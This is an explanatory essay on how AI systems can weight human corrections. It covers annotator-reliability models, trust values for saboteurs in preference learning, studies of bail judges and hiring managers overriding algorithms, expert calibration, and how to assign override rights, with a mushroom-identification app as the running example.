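Dawid–Skene beat majority voting on the first three tasks, though on toxic comments it did slightly worse than training on every label and ignoring who gave it. On the emotions task, where trained raters of similar quality supplied the labels, knowing who gave each label did not help. The researchers built each pool from only the workers who agreed most and least with the known answers. An ordinary crowd has a narrower spread of skill, so the gains would probably be smaller.

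REALM, their own method, trains the model and scores the editors at the same time. It assumes that an editor's label has the probability

P(label) = β · (the model's probability for that label) + (1 − β)/K,

where K is the number of possible answers and β is the editor's estimated expertise. An editor with β = 1 labels as the model predicts, and one with β = 0 guesses at random. The model's prediction takes the place of the majority vote, so the method works even when each item has only one label. Dawid–Skene has nothing to compare in that case. On personal attacks, with one label per comment, REALM reached 92.4%, while training that ignored the editors reached 84.7%.

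It measured expertise poorly on yes/no questions. In simulations with editors who were right 90% of the time, the learned β was between 0.81 and 0.99 on tasks with three to five options. On a task with two options it fell as low as 0.28, which corresponds to an accuracy of 64%. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that reliable labels and random guesses are hardest to tell apart when there are only two answers. Two careless editors who both miss a question will often choose different wrong answers if there are more options, which reveals their carelessness, but with two options they always choose the same one. This is another reason for the mushroom app to ask its editors for the species instead of whether to eat it.

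### Trust values for comparisons

The same idea carries over to editors who compare two answers. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, point out that three well-known RLHF projects treated all feedback as coming from one person, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. A reward model can allow for this by giving each editor a trust value α, which multiplies the difference d between the two answers' scores:

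P(the editor prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αd)).

The trust value, α, works like β in Jeon and colleagues' formula, except that it can be negative. If A scores two points higher than B, an editor with α = −1 prefers A only 12% of the time. The system learns from editors with positive values, ignores those with values near zero, and inverts the choices of saboteurs, whose values are negative.

To handle saboteurs, an older method called Crowd-BT instead gives each editor a fixed probability of reporting the opposite of their preference. An editor who reverses one answer in ten will still get about one in ten wrong when the better answer is obvious. With a positive trust value, mistakes almost disappear as the gap between the scores grows, which seems closer to how honest people behave.

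Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use these trust values in a method called TriTrust-PBRL. (PBRL stands for preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from comparisons of its behaviour.) Training adjusts the scores and the trust values together to give high probability to the choices that editors made. It does this by reducing the total loss over all comparisons, where the loss for each comparison is −ln P and P is the probability that the formula gave to the editor's choice.

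Each comparison changes the editor's trust value by an amount proportional to (y − P(A)) · d, where y is 1 if the editor chose A and 0 otherwise, P(A) is the predicted probability of choosing A, and d is A's lead over B in points. Suppose A leads by two points and the editor's trust value is 0, so P(A) is 0.5. Choosing A raises the value by (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1, and choosing B lowers it by 1. The value tends to rise if the editor mostly picks the better answer and to fall below zero if the editor mostly picks the worse one. If the editor picks at random, the changes average zero when the trust value is 0. At a trust value of 1, P(A) is 0.88 and the average change is (0.5 − 0.88) × 2 = −0.76, which moves the value back towards 0.

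This calculation treats the scores as fixed, but they also change during training. Hosseini and colleagues therefore rescale the trust values so that the largest always has size 1, and they reduce the influence of editors with low trust more sharply than the formula does. Both changes mattered in a walking task with two reliable experts, two random ones and one who always reversed the right answer. With rescaling but without the extra reduction, the reward model kept learning from the random experts and the score stalled at about 550. The full method reached about 950, while a version with fixed reversal probabilities levelled off near 850 and later dropped to about 700.

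The researchers tested TriTrust-PBRL on four simulated control tasks: sweeping an object into a hole, opening a door, making a cheetah-like figure run and making a two-legged figure walk. On the first three, they compared it with PEBBLE, which trusts everyone equally, and with RIME and MCP, which are designed to limit the damage from individual bad comparisons. One of the four simulated experts always gave the reverse of the right answer. On the sweeping task, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, RIME succeeded about half as often, and PEBBLE and MCP almost never did. On the running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800, and the others scored at most 570. The differences were smaller when the bad expert answered at random.

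RIME and MCP weren't designed for someone who is consistently wrong, as the researchers acknowledge, so this test was hard for them. It also favored TriTrust-PBRL, because the simulated saboteur never varied his strategy. In a separate simulation, an adversary who reversed only some of his answers ended up with a trust value near zero or slightly above it. The method could ignore him, but it couldn't correct his answers by inverting them because they weren't consistently wrong.

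A consistent saboteur can be more useful than someone who guesses. On the walking task, with 500 comparisons, two reliable experts and three random ones produced a score of 263. Replacing one random expert with a saboteur raised it to 533. The same swap helped in three of the four pairings the researchers could compare, but the advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

### Why the reliable editors must outnumber the saboteurs

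If we reverse the sign of every score and every trust value, each product αd stays the same, and so does every predicted probability. The data therefore fit equally well whether good warnings have high scores and the mycologist is honest, or good warnings have low scores and the mycologist is a saboteur. We can't find out which is true by collecting more comparisons. The Dawid–Skene method has the same problem. In the example with A, B and C, we could swap every answer, replace each accuracy p with 1 − p, and explain the labels just as well.

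TriTrust-PBRL sets the direction of its scores by starting every editor with the same trust and every score at zero. The first adjustment is therefore close to an unweighted vote, which moves the scores in the right direction if honest editors outnumber saboteurs. From then on, editors who agree with the scores gain trust, and their greater influence reinforces the scores.

With three reliable experts and one saboteur, the method found the right direction in all 200 simulated runs. When three of the four editors were saboteurs, it got the direction wrong in all 200, trusting the saboteurs and inverting the honest expert's corrections. Success also depended on the starting scores. When Hosseini and colleagues started from large random scores instead, the method was right in only 36% of the runs with three reliable experts, because editors who happened to agree with the random scores gained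 trust first.

They then tried every mixture of reliable, random and adversarial experts in a group of ten. The method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones, and about half the time when the numbers were equal. Random experts hardly affected this, although a large number of them could make the result less clear when the other two groups were close in size. So four reliable experts could be enough in a group with three adversarial and three random ones, even though they aren't a majority.

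Hosseini and colleagues also prove that the scores and trust values are otherwise recoverable, up to a constant that doesn't affect any comparison. The proof requires editors to judge overlapping sets of pairs. In the control tasks, each expert judged different pairs, and only the shared reward model connected their judgments. The theorem doesn't cover this case, though the experiments suggest that it often works.

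None of this protects an app if saboteurs recruit more accounts than there are honest editors. The operator needs answers from outside the group to detect a dishonest majority.

### People who are experts on one topic

A system that keeps a single trust value for each editor ignores how their accuracy varies by subject. Suppose one mycologist specialises in boletes and another in *Amanita*, the genus of the death cap. Each is right 95% of the time in her own field and 55% of the time in the other's. If the app sees equal numbers of both kinds of mushroom, each mycologist has an overall accuracy of 75%. Whenever they disagree, their weights cancel and the app has to guess. If it keeps a separate accuracy for each field, it follows the specialist and is right in about 94% of these disagreements.

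In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) trained a reinforcement learning system on two control tasks using four simulated teachers, each more reliable on some questions than others. Asking the best teacher for each question instead of a random one raised the average score from 259 to 890 in a walking task and from 396 to 756 in a pole-balancing task, though the pole-balancing results varied so much across five runs that the size of that gain is uncertain. The researchers told the system which teacher was good at what, so the experiment shows that this knowledge helps but not how a system could learn it.

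A comparison can also span two specialities. If an editor has to compare a bolete with an *Amanita*, a specialist in either one understands only half the question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried choosing pairs of similar behaviours, so that at least one teacher would understand both. This alone lowered the balancing score to 580, possibly because very similar pairs carried little information. When they also favoured questions on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, the score was 794.

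Later methods try to learn the areas of expertise from the feedback. Czempin and colleagues (2025), whose work Hosseini and colleagues describe, learn a reward model together with an expertise value for each annotator that can change with the situation. They assume that nobody is adversarial, and they use a trusted set of comparisons to choose which version of the trained model to keep. Ghiasvand and colleagues extend REALM with a table with one row per editor and one column per task. When only one simulated editor was reliable on each of three tasks, their largest model reached 61.4%, compared with 54.9% for training that ignored the editors and 64.8% for training on the true answers. The system had a task label for each question, but real corrections don't arrive sorted, and someone has to decide how broad each topic should be, such as whether to treat all boletes as one topic.

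Dividing corrections into finer topics also leaves less evidence about each one. A hobbyist with 60 corrections spread evenly over twelve groups of fungi has five in each group, and three right out of five is weak evidence of her accuracy. A common solution is to start from the editor's overall accuracy and adjust it gradually as she makes more corrections on the topic. Suppose she is right 80% of the time overall and the app treats this as ten imaginary answers on each topic, eight of them right. Three right out of five boletes then gives her an estimate of 11/15, or 73%. If she continues at the same rate, with 30 right out of 50, the estimate falls to 63%.

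### Choosing which editor to ask

The mycologist's time is expensive, so the app shouldn't send her every photo. Freedman and colleagues treat asking as an action with a cost and let the system plan whom to ask and when. In their main example, a program recommends conferences to a PhD student without knowing which kinds of papers she needs. Each day it either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors to compare two kinds of paper. One professor answers at random, one is very noisy, and one is almost always right.

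The planner keeps a probability for each possible set of relevance scores and asks a question when the answer could improve its later choices. Across 20 versions of the problem, it earned more than simpler schemes that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. It needed to choose which professor to ask as well as when to ask. When it could choose only the timing and was given a random professor, it typically failed to find the best conference.

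A professor who sometimes errs can be more informative than one who never does. The one who never errs will choose theory papers over benchmark papers whether the theory papers are slightly better or ten times better. A less reliable professor makes more mistakes when two options are close, so how often he errs indicates the size of the gap. With β = 0.5, he picks the better option 62% of the time if the gap is one point and 88% of the time if it is four. But this advantage can be tiny. The noisy professor in the paper's example has β = 0.01, and changing the gap by two points changes how often he picks the better option by only half a percentage point. The program would need about 10,000 answers to detect that change, but each run lasted only 1,000 days.

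Freedman and colleagues also applied the planner to a simulated vaccine trial, in which the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests. A symptom survey cost $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a laboratory test $62. The planner found the best vaccine with few tests. A strategy that never tested anyone scored slightly higher during the trial because it saved the cost of testing, but it never identified the best vaccine.

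In the mushroom app, the value of asking someone depends on the threshold for recommending a meal. If the mushroom in a photo has a 60% chance of being edible and the threshold is 99.9%, a hobbyist's agreement would raise the chance to only 69%. The app would give the same warning either way, so there is no point in asking him about that meal, though his answer might still help train the model.

### Does agreement measure accuracy or conformity?

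Any method that scores editors against one another might penalize the person who knows best. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) raises this objection to datasets that treat the average label as the truth. An annotator whose labels are far from the average then counts as biased, even if she belongs to the community a comment is about and understands the comment better than the other annotators do. The paper also cites interviews by Kapania and colleagues, in which practitioners could not tell minority opinions from mistakes.

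The mycologist and two hobbyists each label the same ten photos. She gets all ten right, but the hobbyists learned from the same faulty field guide and both get the same four wrong. The hobbyists give the same label to every photo, so the majority always sides with them. With one success and one failure added to each person's record, each hobbyist has an estimated accuracy of 11/12 and a weight of 2.40, while the mycologist has 7/12 and a weight of 0.34. Further rounds can't correct this, because the higher weights give the hobbyists even more influence over the guesses.

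The outcome is different if the hobbyists make their mistakes independently. For an editor with accuracy p, let c = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Two independent editors agree with probability (1 + c₁c₂)/2, so their agreement rate reveals the product c₁c₂. With three editors there are three such products, and

c₁² = (c₁c₂)(c₁c₃) / (c₂c₃).

Take a mycologist who is right 90% of the time and two hobbyists who are right 60% of the time. She agrees with each of them on 58% of photos, while they agree with each other on only 52%. The products are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, which gives c₁² = 0.64. Her c is therefore 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%, and nobody had to look up a single answer. (The square root could also be −0.8, which would make her accuracy 10%. This is the sign ambiguity again.)

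So the objection holds when people share the same mistakes, but an outnumbered expert can stand out if the people around her are wrong in different ways. With the agreement rates from the faulty field guide, the same formula gives the mycologist an accuracy of 60% and the hobbyists 100%, exactly the wrong way round. Even when mistakes are independent, the operator needs a lot of data. With 100 photos, each agreement rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the difference between 58% and 52%.

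*Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) offers a partial remedy when feedback comes as comparisons. It looks for minority groups whose members agree with one another and keeps their combined preferences separate from the majority's. This could prevent hobbyists from outvoting five mycologists who agree, but it wouldn't help a lone mycologist because it relies on agreement within a group.

A system can also use evidence that doesn't come from the editors. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, trained a program to play a small version of Pac-Man with feedback from eight simulated trainers, whose accuracies ranged from 20% to 90%. Much like Dawid–Skene, the method guesses which moves were good, scores the trainers against those guesses and repeats. But its guesses also draw on the points the program wins in the game.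 Its estimates of the trainers' accuracies converged on the true values for all eight. In separate runs with one trainer, a trainer who was right 20% of the time was as useful as one who was right 80% of the time. A lone trainer can't be scored by agreement with others. The mushroom app has no score comparable to the game's points, and its operator can't wait for people to fall ill to find out which editors were wrong.

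*E$^3$mo-Bench* describes its reliability values as estimates within a model, not as independently measured accuracy. The mushroom app should make the same distinction. A score based on agreement doesn't show how often someone was right, because the right answers never became known.

### Questions with known answers

The most direct way to give an editor a track record is to mix in questions whose answers the operator already knows. The mushroom app could occasionally show a photo of a specimen that a laboratory has identified, without telling the editor it's a test. If the mycologist identified it correctly, the app would give her corrections more weight, even if every hobbyist disagreed with her. Known answers also remove the sign ambiguity, because the operator can tell a reliable editor in an unreliable crowd from an editor who is usually wrong.

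Freedman and colleagues show how to estimate editors' relative reliability from their answers to the same comparison when we know which option is better. If the mycologist picks the better of two warnings 88% of the time and a hobbyist does so 73% of the time, their log-odds of choosing correctly are about 2 and 1, so her reliability parameter, β, is about twice his.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies such questions as a way to encourage effort as well as measure it. In one of its models, an annotator's commitment plays the role of β. An annotator who can recognise the test questions could make an effort on those and guess on the rest, so the operator has to disguise them and keep replacing them.

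The main drawback of test questions is how many are needed. An editor who gets 18 out of 20 right has an accuracy between 68% and 99%, with 95% confidence, so her weight could be anything from 0.8 to more than 4. If one photo in ten is a test, she has to label 200 photos to provide even this much evidence, and many volunteers will stop long before that. Testing her separately on twelve groups of fungi would take 240 test questions. Her answers would reveal a lot about her accuracy, but the model would learn almost nothing about mushrooms from them because the operator already had the labels.

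The answer key also has to be right. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, trained a system to predict simulated people's ratings from the scores of ten language-model judges. The system explained 58% of the variation in those ratings, compared with 50% for a simple average of the scores. It tolerated moderate random noise in the ratings, but the figure fell below 40% when half of the simulated raters had a consistent bias, such as avoiding extreme scores. If the mushroom app took its test answers from the faulty field guide, it would again reward the hobbyists for repeating the guide's mistakes.

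An operator with a small laboratory budget can start by testing the disputed photos. In the ten-photo example, the mycologist and the hobbyists disagree about four, and testing those would raise her weight from 0.34 to 2.40 and lower each hobbyist's from 2.40 to 0.34. But disputed photos are probably harder than average, so scores based only on them would underrate most editors. Testing only disputed photos would also miss mistakes that all the editors share. If all three call a death cap edible, only a random check will send that photo to the laboratory.

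## Do experts make better corrections than novices?

A bail court can find out whether a correction was right by waiting, whereas the operator of the mushroom app needs a laboratory. After a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court learns whether he comes to his hearings and whether the police arrest him again. Many courts also give their judges a computed risk score with a recommendation. Judges are free to reject the recommendation, and their rejections form a long record of experts correcting a machine.

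### Bail judges against a risk score

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges who decided 37,855 cases in a large US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant on factors such as prior convictions and age at first arrest, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations.

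Counting each judge's failures would be misleading. A judge who releases only the 70 safest-looking defendants out of 100 will probably see less misconduct than one who releases 95, even if she is no better at telling who is dangerous. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

Δ is the misconduct rate among the defendants a judge released, minus what that rate would have been if the court had released the same share of defendants, starting with those with the lowest risk scores.

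Misconduct here means missing a hearing or getting arrested again. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants in the same order has a Δ of zero. If she is better than the algorithm at identifying risky defendants, her Δ is negative.

The second term is hard to measure because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. The researchers could estimate it because defendants went before whichever judge was on duty, so judges who worked similar shifts saw similar mixes of people. Suppose that among low-scoring defendants one judge releases 80%, another 90% and a third 99%. The third judge releases almost the entire group, so the misconduct rate among those released is close to the whole group's rate. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers drew a line through the judges'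 results and extended it to 100%. Repeating this for a range of score cutoffs gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate they needed.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, about 15% of the usual rate. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. The other 10% beat the algorithm. The 90% and 10% figures also appear in the version that Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

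The lottery figure is the least reliable of these. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 42% to 97%. The 90% figure is more reliable, with a standard error of 6 points, and it barely changed when the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. The weighting matters because without it, a judge who tolerates missed hearings to prevent violence would look incompetent when she only has different priorities.

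### What the better judges did differently

Judges' CVs would have given an operator little help in choosing which judges to trust. Angelova and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a judge's performance and her years of experience, law degree or past as a prosecutor. Better judges did not override more or less often than the others. The only significant predictor was a background in law enforcement, and former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, the opposite of what someone who trusts practical experience would expect.

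With only 62 judges, the study could have missed a modest benefit of experience. Its standard was also generous, since it put a judge in the better group unless she was at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm. All 62 were working judges, so the results don't show how a member of the public would have done.

Past performance was much more informative. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and the correlation between the two halves was 0.64 after they allowed for noise. A judge whose estimated Δ was one point higher than a colleague's in the earlier half had a Δ about 0.7 points higher, on average, in the later half.

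To find out where the skill came from, the researchers built a model that predicted the judges' release decisions from the facts that the algorithm also used. If both groups had followed their predictable habits, their defendants' misconduct rates would have been nearly identical, and slightly above the algorithm's. The better judges did better than their habits would have, and the weaker judges did worse. The difference therefore probably comes from how they used information that the algorithm didn't have, such as details of the charge, a defendant's mental health or a note from a pretrial officer.

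The weaker judges were harsher than the better judges towards defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted much. They were more lenient towards defendants whom a pretrial officer had flagged as a possible danger, even though those flags did predict misconduct. They also overreacted to recent cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly moved. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race.

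The mycologist who has smelled a mushroom has information that the app lacks, and so does a hobbyist who read about a poisoning in this morning's newspaper. If both override an "edible" label, their log entries will look identical. If the app asked for a reason with each override, its operator could learn which reasons tend to come with correct labels and add the useful ones to the model's inputs, as Angelova and colleagues suggest for the information that skilled judges use.

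### When the algorithm is the weaker party

Another bail study favoured the judge over the algorithm. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation in a randomly chosen subset of cases. Across 1,891 first arrests, the judge agreed with the tool about 6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but made no fewer mistakes. Following the tool automatically would have been worse than letting the judge decide without it, mainly because more people who wouldn't have committed a new crime would have been required to post cash bail. The data are interim, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of their method.

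The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Wisconsin trial tested the tool's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's. A tool can rank people well and still do badly on this test if its designers set the threshold for cash bail too low. Comparing at equal release rates removes the threshold's effect and tests only the ranking. An operator should likewise remove the threshold's effect when comparing how well her editors and her model tell mushrooms apart. To decide whether to ship the app with its current settings, she should test the app's actual recommendations.

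Evidence from medicine is mixed too. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and others, who found that most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, had no measurable justification, and that many physicians' decisions were no better than random. But they also cite Finkelstein and others, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

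### Overrides in hiring and retail

A manager who hires against a test score is also overriding a model. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) followed 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire anyone they liked. After the firms adopted the test, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires from 400,000 applicants.

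The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, or a red applicant ahead of a yellow or green one. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. They should have ended up with better workers if they made exceptions only when they had noticed something good about a candidate. Staying in the job is a reasonable measure of success here, because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days and the firms had spent weeks training them. The managers also didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers, since more exceptions didn't go with higher productivity at the firms that recorded output per hour.

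The test raised average tenure by about 15%, according to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of the study. The evidence on managers' exceptions is less certain because Hoffman and colleagues had no record of job offers. If three green applicants turned down a job and the manager then hired a yellow one, she would appear to have overridden the test. The researchers also didn't assign discretion at random, so a manager may have made more exceptions because her green applicants were weak that month. They tried to control for both problems but couldn't rule them out.

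Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) avoided this kind of problem by running a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override the software that made stocking decisions. Their overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% on average, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because the software had little sales history to learn from, while a merchant might know that a new car model was about to need the part. This fits the advice from the study of IT contracts to give experts more say the less a case resembles the training data.

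### Giving the algorithm the same weight every time

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people use naïve advice weighting, which means they average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using roughly the same weights in every case, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. Overrides would rarely do harm if people made them only when they had such extra information.

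Suppose a stallholder's software forecasts that she will sell 100 boxes of mushrooms on each of two days. The first is an ordinary day. She has a vague feeling that she'll sell 120, but she sells 100. On the second day she knows there is a festival in town, so she expects to sell 160, and does. If she always averages her guess with the forecast, she prepares 110 boxes on the ordinary day, which is 10 too many, and 130 on the festival day, which is 30 too few. No fixed weight gets both days right, because her own guess needs a weight of zero on the first day and one on the second.

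In the researchers' first online experiment, participants forecast demand for products with an algorithm's help, and the habit raised their errors by 20% to 61%. Their errors fell when the researchers told them which facts the algorithm used. The mushroom app could easily do the same by stating on screen that its verdict takes account of the photo, the date and the place. The mycologist would then know that the app has already considered the season but not the smell.

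A system can also get better corrections by changing the question it asks. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for their own forecast with asking how far the algorithm should move its forecast to account for information it doesn't use. The paper proves in simplified models that the second question leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors. The stallholder would answer "no change" on the ordinary day and "60 more" on the festival day. She doesn't have to repeat the part of the calculation that the software already does well, so she can't add random errors to it.

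Experts, too, can struggle to combine an AI's findings with their own. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues report, in a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), that radiologists gave an AI's findings too little weight relative to their own. The radiologists also ignored the overlap between the two, which makes agreement weaker evidence, as it does when hobbyists share a field guide. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) attribute people's reluctance to follow a confident AI mainly to overconfidence in their own information, and less to distrust of the AI. If that holds for mushroom editors, telling them how accurate they are will help more than telling them how accurate the app is.

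### Experts and novices on the same task

None of these studies had a group of novices. *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality* (Ou, Mayer and Butz, 2023) compared 60 participants with different levels of expertise. The three tasks were summarising a text, adjusting the colours of a photo and simplifying a 3D model. On each round, the system showed four versions and the participant sorted them into categories from "excellent" to "terrible", with an "I don't know" box for versions they couldn't judge. The system then used the ranking to generate four new versions, and the participant could stop at any point.

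Novices reached the same quality as experts, stopped sooner and were more satisfied with their results. The experts expressed more definite preferences, went through more rounds and stayed dissatisfied. The researchers had expected people with more expertise to get better results and to be happier with them.

The form of the correction probably explains much of this. Participants only had to recognise the better of several 3D models, while the optimiser produced them. Each task was also partly a matter of taste. Mushrooms are different because the deadly species and the edible one can look equally appealing to someone who doesn't know about the sac at the base of the stem, and a ranking interface wouldn't supply that knowledge.

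Sixty people are also too few to establish that two groups are equal. If they were split evenly between experts and novices, the study would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. With a difference of 0.7, the average expert does better than about three-quarters of novices. A smaller advantage could easily be missed and still matter to an operator who collects thousands of corrections. The result is stronger evidence that novices can do well on such tasks than that expertise adds nothing.

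*RuleEdit* (Lee and Teo, 2026) studied 21 people on a task where knowledge matters more. The experts were therapists with experience of stroke rehabilitation, and the novices were students and other health professionals. Both groups watched videos of people, most of them stroke survivors, raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They rated the movement, saw a neural network's rating, and then accepted or overrode it. In one condition, they also saw a warning when the network's rating conflicted with simple rules about joint movement.

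The warnings improved the combined performance of person and network by 14%. People accepted fewer of the network's mistakes and less often changed a right answer to a wrong one. Twenty-one participants were enough to show this because each tried the system with and without the warnings, which cancels out differences in skill between people. The study was far too small to compare experts with novices reliably, however, because with about ten people in each group it could reliably detect only a gap of more than 1.2 standard deviations.

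Participants could also relabel cases or change the thresholds in the rules. The system left the neural network unchanged and combined its ratings with those from the edited rules. When participants saw a preview of an edit's effect, the gain in performance on the patient they were working on rose from 11.5% to 36.4%. But when Lee and Teo pooled the edits and applied them to everyone, performance could get worse. A therapist may be right that one patient's shoulder movement is acceptable and still write a rule that fails for the next patient, so her correction deserves weight only within a narrow scope.

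Chatbot developers face the same choice when they hire people to judge text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, asked annotators whether each of 300 articles was written by a person or a language model. The majority vote of five frequent users of such models was wrong about only one article, although none of the five had special training. Annotators with little experience of the models did about as well as chance. The expert group had only five people, so the exact figure may not generalise, but the gap is large. The useful expertise was familiarity with AI-generated text, which few CVs would mention. Detecting such text is also a narrower task than rating a chatbot's medical advice, where a frequent user might recognise the style but miss a dangerous dose.

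### Credentials or test scores?

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman et al., 2011) tested whether reputation predicts accuracy. Groups of experts predicted how well they and their colleagues would do on a set of questions, then answered the questions. They largely agreed about who would do best, but their rankings predicted actual performance poorly.

The mushroom app's operator might therefore prefer to weight her mycologists by test results. Roger Cooke's "classical model", which risk analysts have used for questions about volcanoes and nuclear safety, does this for experts who estimate quantities. Each expert answers test questions by giving a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. If an expert is well calibrated, about one of 20 true values should fall below the range, nine between its low end and the middle estimate, nine between the middle estimate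 and its high end, and one above the range. If nine of the 20 fall outside, the expert is badly overconfident. An expert's weight is a score for this calibration multiplied by a score for how narrow the ranges are. Experts whose calibration is too poor get no weight.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weighting with a plain average of the experts in 33 panels. Performance weighting won in 32 of them, but this proves little because it was scored on the same questions that had set the weights. With the weights set on 80% of the questions and the panels scored on the rest, it still won in 26. These wins were on a score that combines calibration with how narrow the ranges are. The plain average was better calibrated, but performance weighting gave much narrower ranges. Performance weighting may therefore be the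 wrong choice for a mushroom app, where a narrow range that misses the truth can kill someone.

Robert Clemen questioned performance weighting in 2008. He left out one test question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and found no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that this procedure is unfair to performance weighting because dropping a question raises the relative weight of the experts who did worst on it, and the panel then has to answer that question. His objection is sound, and it is why the later study held back a fifth of the questions instead of one. This reduces the bias but may not remove it.

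Both sides agree that a handful of test questions can't separate good experts from lucky ones. An operator with 20 test answers from each mycologist should probably exclude those who do no better than guessing, give the others similar weights, and let the weights diverge as more answers come in. A degree in mycology is still a reasonable basis for the starting weight, because the operator has to decide how much to trust a new editor before she has answered any test questions.

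## Should experts have stronger rights to override than novices?

A learning system can weight corrections by degrees, but a right to override is usually all or nothing. A mushroom identification app can count a mycologist's correction for more than a hobbyist's, but when either of them marks a mushroom "poisonous", the label either changes or doesn't. The operator has to decide beforehand whose correction is enough to change it.

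Even good editors can add mistakes when a model is already accurate, because most of the labels they review are correct. Suppose the app labels 1,000 photos and gets 950 right. An editor who reviews them all, catches 80% of the mistakes and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct labels will fix 40 labels and ruin 95, raising the number of mistakes from 50 to 105. If a label changes only when two such editors reject it independently, they fix 32 and ruin about 10, which leaves about 28 mistakes. Requiring a third editor lowers the total only to about 25. These figures assume that each editor judges the photo herself instead of just approving a colleague's decision.

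### Seven ways to assign the right

| Design | Mistake it prevents | Mistake it causes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rights for everyone | A correct objection has no effect because a novice made it | Vandals and beginners change labels as easily as experts do |
| Rights by credential | Beginners override good verdicts | Skilled amateurs can't fix errors, and weak experts can add them |
| Rights earned by track record | People who are usually wrong override the model | A newcomer who is right has to wait, and a saboteur can build a record on easy cases |
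| Rights limited to a topic | A bolete specialist overrules the app on *Amanita* | Nobody has the right to fix a case that falls between topics |
| Small adjustments only | One person makes a very large error | Nobody can fix a model that is badly wrong |
| A second person's approval | A slip or a lone saboteur changes the outcome | A good correction fails because no second person is available |
| Review before a correction spreads | A bad correction reaches other users | Other users keep seeing the old mistake during the review |

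An operator can combine these designs, and can also limit an override right to changes in one direction. The mushroom app could let any hobbyist change "edible" to "poisonous" at once, but require the mycologist or two independent editors for the opposite change. This would produce some needless warnings.

Credentials can be unreliable, although they look like the easiest of the seven to administer. In the bail study, years of experience did not identify the judges who made good overrides, and online a credential may be false. A prominent Wikipedia editor known as Essjay claimed to be a tenured professor of religion and sometimes cited his degrees in arguments about articles. In 2007 he turned out to be a 24-year-old without those degrees. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales then proposed checking credentials, but the community didn't adopt the idea.

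Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, tried basing editorial rights on credentials. His encyclopedia Citizendium, which opened to the public in 2007, let only people with suitable qualifications approve articles. It collected about 17,000 articles, but its experts approved fewer than 200 of them. Citizendium also had to compete with the much larger Wikipedia, so its approval rule may not be the main reason it stayed small.

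### How Wikipedia grades its editors

Wikipedia lets anyone edit most articles and undo other people's edits, but it gives some editors additional rights. According to its user access levels page, an account becomes "autoconfirmed" after four days and ten edits, and "extended confirmed" after 30 days and 500 edits. Editors have to request some other rights, such as permission to review pending changes, and show that they need them. The English edition's roughly 800 administrators, who can protect pages and block users, get their powers through a community process.

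The two automatic ranks matter mostly on protected pages. Under Wikipedia's protection policy, an administrator can limit editing of a page to autoconfirmed accounts ("semi-protection"), to extended confirmed accounts or to administrators. The middle level covers about 14,000 pages in an encyclopedia of some seven million articles. On a few contentious topics, an arbitration committee limits all editing to extended confirmed accounts. Elsewhere, administrators should choose the lowest level that stops the disruption, keep it for as short a time as possible and generally not protect a page before any disruption occurs.

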